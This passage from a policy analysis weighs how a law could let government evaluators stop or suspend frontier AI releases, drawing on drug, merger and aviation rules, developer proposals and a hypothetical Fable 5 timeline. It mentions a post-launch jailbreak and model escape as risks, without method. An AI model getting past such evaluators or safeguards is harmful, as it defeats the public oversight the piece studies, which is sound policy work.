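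- Merging companies usually wait 30 days. If the government asks for more information, they have to wait until 30 days after both have supplied it. They can then complete the deal unless a court stops them.

The rule for drug trials is a better model for a limited release of an AI system than for a public launch. The first trials usually involve only 20 to 80 people, and doctors monitor them, while a public AI launch can reach millions of people on its first day. The FDA can also order a hold because it has too little information to judge the risk, so its evaluators don't have to prove within 30 days that a drug is dangerous.

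Whether the law allows or blocks sale when a review is unfinished at its deadline, someone has a reason to stall. If the model goes on sale, the developer gains by answering questions slowly. If it stays off the market, an understaffed or hostile agency can block it by doing nothing. Merger law discourages slow answers by starting the second waiting period only after the companies have answered. An AI law could likewise start the review period only when evaluators have working access to both versions of the model.

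If evaluators ran out of time, the official could take one 30-day extension, during which the developer could offer a hosted model to a limited group of customers. After that, the developer could ask a judge to order a decision within a week. An open-weight model would stay unreleased until the official decided.

What happens by default when a review period ends can matter more than how long the period lasts. A 14-day period that ends in a limited release could protect the public better than a 90-day period that ends in a full launch even though an overloaded agency hasn't finished its review. The debate over Executive Order 14409 concentrated on length. Some industry officials wanted to cut the 90 days in the May draft to 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm.

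### A penalty that costs more than waiting

Sixth, ignoring the decision has to cost the developer more than obeying it. Even the EU's maximum fine might not be enough if a month's delay would drive customers to a rival.

American food and drug law relies on more than fines. Selling an unapproved drug is a crime, and the government can seize the stock. Executives can also be personally liable. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rats in a warehouse, because he had the authority to prevent the violation.

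An AI law could make a company surrender what it earned from an unlawful release. If the chance of enforcement were 50 per cent, the penalty would have to be at least twice those earnings to deter the company. The law would also have to make the company take the model down, because otherwise the company would keep the customers it had gained. Anthropic (2026) proposed in its *Advanced AI Framework* that penalties rise with a company's worldwide revenue and with repeated violations.

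The government can seize pills, but it can't seize every copy of an open-weight model, so the penalty for releasing one has to deter the company before it publishes the parameters.

### Evaluators who can afford to say no

The seventh condition is independence, both from developers and from politicians who want a particular answer. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX on its behalf. A House committee reported in 2020 that 39 per cent of those who answered a 2016 company survey had perceived undue pressure. Congress responded that December with a law that tightened FAA control over these employees and over the certification of critical new features.

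The FAA relied on Boeing because the company had engineers and knowledge that the agency lacked. AI evaluators depend on developers for the same reason, but their position is weaker because frontier developers write their own safety frameworks, whereas Boeing's employees had to apply the government's standards.

Anthropic suggests paying private evaluators from a common industry fund and, in high-stakes cases, assigning them to companies at random so that a company can't choose a lenient one. In *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, an analysis for the Institute for Security and Technology, Khan (2026) asks whether private evaluators are necessary, since there are only about five frontier developers and the government might be able to do the assessments itself more quickly and with fewer conflicts of interest. According to MeriTalk, Representative Josh Gottheimer, who introduced the American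 AI Security Act, thinks private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews.

Government evaluators need steady funding. The FDA charges more than $4 million for a typical new drug application, whether or not it approves the drug. An AI agency could charge a similar fee, but Congress has to renew the drug fees every five years, and the FDA negotiates its performance targets with the industry before each renewal. A permanent fee set by statute would give companies less influence. The White House removed one CAISI director after four days, so a fixed term for the AI agency's director would help against political pressure.

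### Reasons, appeals and rivals

Eighth, the official has to give written reasons, and the developer needs a quick appeal. The FDA must explain a clinical hold in writing within 30 days, and must reply within 30 days after the company responds to all the problems. Those two periods can add up to 60 days, which would be too long for most AI disputes. In merger cases, the government has to persuade a judge before it can block a deal, which protects companies better but leaves the burden of proof with the government. An AI law could combine the two approaches by letting the official impose a short hold at once and requiring a court hearing within days.

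Written reasons also make abuse harder to hide. The Center for American Progress worries that an administration could secretly demand changes to what a model says about politics in return for permission to release it. It also worries that officials could accept the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and refuse the Democratic National Committee. To review such a decision properly, a judge would need a record of who made it and why.

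Ninth, the same rule has to cover every rival with an equally capable model. Otherwise, the company under review loses customers while the dangerous ability reaches the public anyway. Each manufacturer of a new drug needs approval for its own product, so one company can't skip the trials because a competitor has done them. But a drug sold only in China does little harm to patients in Ohio, whereas an attacker anywhere can use a Chinese open-weight model against an Ohio hospital.

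### Proposals from the developers

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a framework that would require a CAISI evaluation but give CAISI no power to block a release. The requirement would take effect once CAISI had enough staff and expertise. Developers would have to publish the findings and say how they had responded. CAISI would get a permanent legal basis, and evaluations would cover the safeguards as well as the model.

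The plan therefore meets the condition on the trigger and partly meets the one on independence, but it fails the conditions on the power to stop a release and on what happens by default when time runs out. Khan suggests a time-limited extension if CAISI misses its deadline, instead of letting the developer launch.

OpenAI also wants to bar federal agencies from using frontier systems that have not undergone a recognised evaluation. This would give developers a commercial reason to have their systems evaluated, but the proposal does not require a good result.

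OpenAI went further in September. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, called for mandatory national rules and shared standards for when companies should slow or stop development. But he still pointed to the June blueprint as the path to a federal law and did not say that CAISI should be able to block a release.

Anthropic's June framework comes closer to the conditions. It offers legislators several ways to block or deter dangerous releases, including bans on further releases and, in extreme cases, limits on models already in use. It would hold models with equivalent capabilities to the same standard and give developers an expedited appeal. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse the company of using strict rules to lock in its dominance. The article appeared on 10 June, two days before the government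 ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5.

One optional safeguard in the framework could make the power hard to use. It would let the agency act only on specific violations, such as a missing report or an outside evaluator's finding of significant catastrophic risk, and not on its own assessment. If someone discovered a serious jailbreak after evaluators had cleared a model, the agency might have to wait for the evaluators to change their minds.

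Anthropic has since given members of Congress a draft bill that is narrower still. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), only the Commerce Department could act against a model, and it would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt it. The risk would have to be near-term, come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model's escape, and threaten harm on the scale set in the FRONTIER Act. The bill would protect developers well against arbitrary orders, but a dangerous model would stay on sale until the government won in court.

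### Proposals from outside the companies

The Atlantic Council wants to split the work that the Commerce Department did privately in June. CAISI would assess the model, CISA would supply threat information, and the export-control bureau would enforce a restriction only if CAISI had made a written finding. Before suspending a widely used model, the government would have to find "broad, ongoing harm". The finding would go to Congress within 48 hours, and the order would expire after 30 days unless new evidence justified renewing it.

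These rules would meet the condition on reasons and prevent an emergency order from becoming permanent. But requiring ongoing harm is too strict for the worst dangers, because officials could not suspend a model until people had misused it. A finding of serious and imminent risk would be a better test. The proposal also deals mainly with models already on sale, so it would need a separate rule for models before release.

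The Federation of American Scientists concentrates on independence. It objects that under Executive Order 14409 the director of the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It proposes government-funded research centres as assessors. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't rely on money from AI developers. It also proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners. Both changes would improve the executive order, but federal agencies would keep the final decision on assessments and companies could still decline to take part.

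### How existing arrangements score

In the table, "yes" means an arrangement largely meets the condition, and "partly" means it leaves an important gap. The scores are judgements about the rules as they stood in early December 2026.

| Condition | CAISI's agreements | Executive Order 14409 | EU AI Act | New York's RAISE Act | Export-control letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger outside the developer's control | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
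| Access to both versions of the model | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No |
| Threshold for withholding fixed in advance | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Official who can stop or condition release | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| No automatic public release on timeout | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Penalty larger than the gain | No | No | Partly | No | Yes |
| Independent evaluators with secure funding | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No |
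| Written reasons and quick appeal | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Equal application to rivals | No | No | Yes | Partly | No |

The executive order's threshold determines which models the government examines, not which ones it should hold back. A developer also has little basis for an appeal, because the White House stated that the order creates no legally enforceable rights.

The EU AI Act best meets the requirements for making evaluation results binding. Its main weakness is that it doesn't guarantee the AI Office access to a model before release. Companies can challenge the Commission in court, although European cases often take years.

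New York only partly meets the threshold requirement because companies write their own thresholds. Its attorney general has to go to court to impose a penalty, so a company gets a hearing, but this process doesn't provide a quick ruling on a release.

Export-control letters are binding but involve hardly any procedure. They get partial credit on timeouts because a restriction lasts until the government lifts it, but the government has no deadline for deciding. Congress could make the letters much fairer by requiring published criteria, written findings and an appeal process. The EU would mainly need to require a review before release.

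### The Fable 5 case under all nine conditions

Suppose a law meeting all nine conditions had applied to Fable 5. It would have given evaluators 30 days and forbidden release if the commercial version provided attack abilities above a published level. After release, the director of the testing agency could have ordered immediate repairs, and could have suspended the model if evidence showed that it exceeded that level.

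The dates of the launch and the government's letter are real. The rest is a reconstruction that assumes Anthropic finished the model a month before launch and officials received Amazon's report on the day they acted.

- 10 May: Anthropic gives evaluators Fable 5 with and without its safeguards, and the clock starts.
- 9 June: The evaluators have found no universal jailbreak. The director clears the model and publishes the reasons, and Anthropic launches it on the same day as it really did.
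- 12 June: Amazon's report arrives. The director gives Anthropic the evidence and orders it to block the technique that evening, even if a crude filter also refuses harmless programming requests. Other users keep their access. Evaluators repeat the attack on Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7.
- 14 June: The results are ready. If Anthropic is right that the jailbreak reveals only minor abilities, the director leaves the model on sale and sets a deadline for a more precise filter. If the jailbreak opens the way to much stronger abilities, the director suspends the model and gives Anthropic written reasons.
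- 16 June: If there is a suspension, the finding has reached Congress within 48 hours.
- 19 June: A judge hears Anthropic's appeal, in private where the evidence is classified.
- 1 July: If the judge upholds the suspension and the new filter takes as long as it really did, Fable 5 returns after 17 days.
- 14 July: A suspension still in force expires unless the director produces new evidence.

If Anthropic's account is correct, the public would have kept access instead of losing it for 19 days. If the government had evidence of a much greater danger, the suspension would have been only two days shorter, but Anthropic and its customers would have known the reason for it.

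The equal-treatment rule could have made the result more disruptive. If GPT-5.5 had also crossed the published level, the director would have had to suspend it too. The director could have barred American companies from selling access to Kimi K2.7, but could not have recalled copies of the model. Officials could avoid this disruption by restricting only models that add to what attackers can already do, but then one careless release would lower the standard for every later model.

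### What the regime would cost

The 30-day review could have kept Anthropic's model off the market for longer than the real suspension did. If evaluators could start only when the model was ready for sale, the launch would have moved from 9 June to 9 July, and Anthropic would have lost 30 days of sales instead of 19. However, customers can plan around a later launch more easily than a sudden shutdown, and rivals would have faced the same review. If evaluators had tested earlier versions during training and needed only the last ten days of the review for the finished model, the launch would have moved to 19 June.

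The pre-launch review also might not have prevented the problem, since none of the testers who examined Fable 5 before its actual launch reported the flaw that Amazon's researchers found. Most of the benefit here would have come from the post-launch procedure. Pre-launch review is more valuable for open-weight models and models with dangerous biological abilities, because suspending them later may not undo the damage.

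The testing agency would need much more money than CAISI has. Khan estimates that an earlier House draft implied funding of roughly $100 million a year. If the agency reviewed three models a month, it could spend about $2.8 million on each, less than the fee for a typical new drug application. A large developer could easily pay that. Staff would also have to be available at weekends, and courts would need judges with security clearances who could hear a case within days.

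The review would also delay models that deserve approval. If two of the 36 models reviewed each year deserved a refusal, the other 34 would still reach the public up to a month late. Doctors, programmers and security teams would go without any help those models could have given them in that month. Limited releases during the review would reduce this loss, especially for security teams, but most users would still have to wait.
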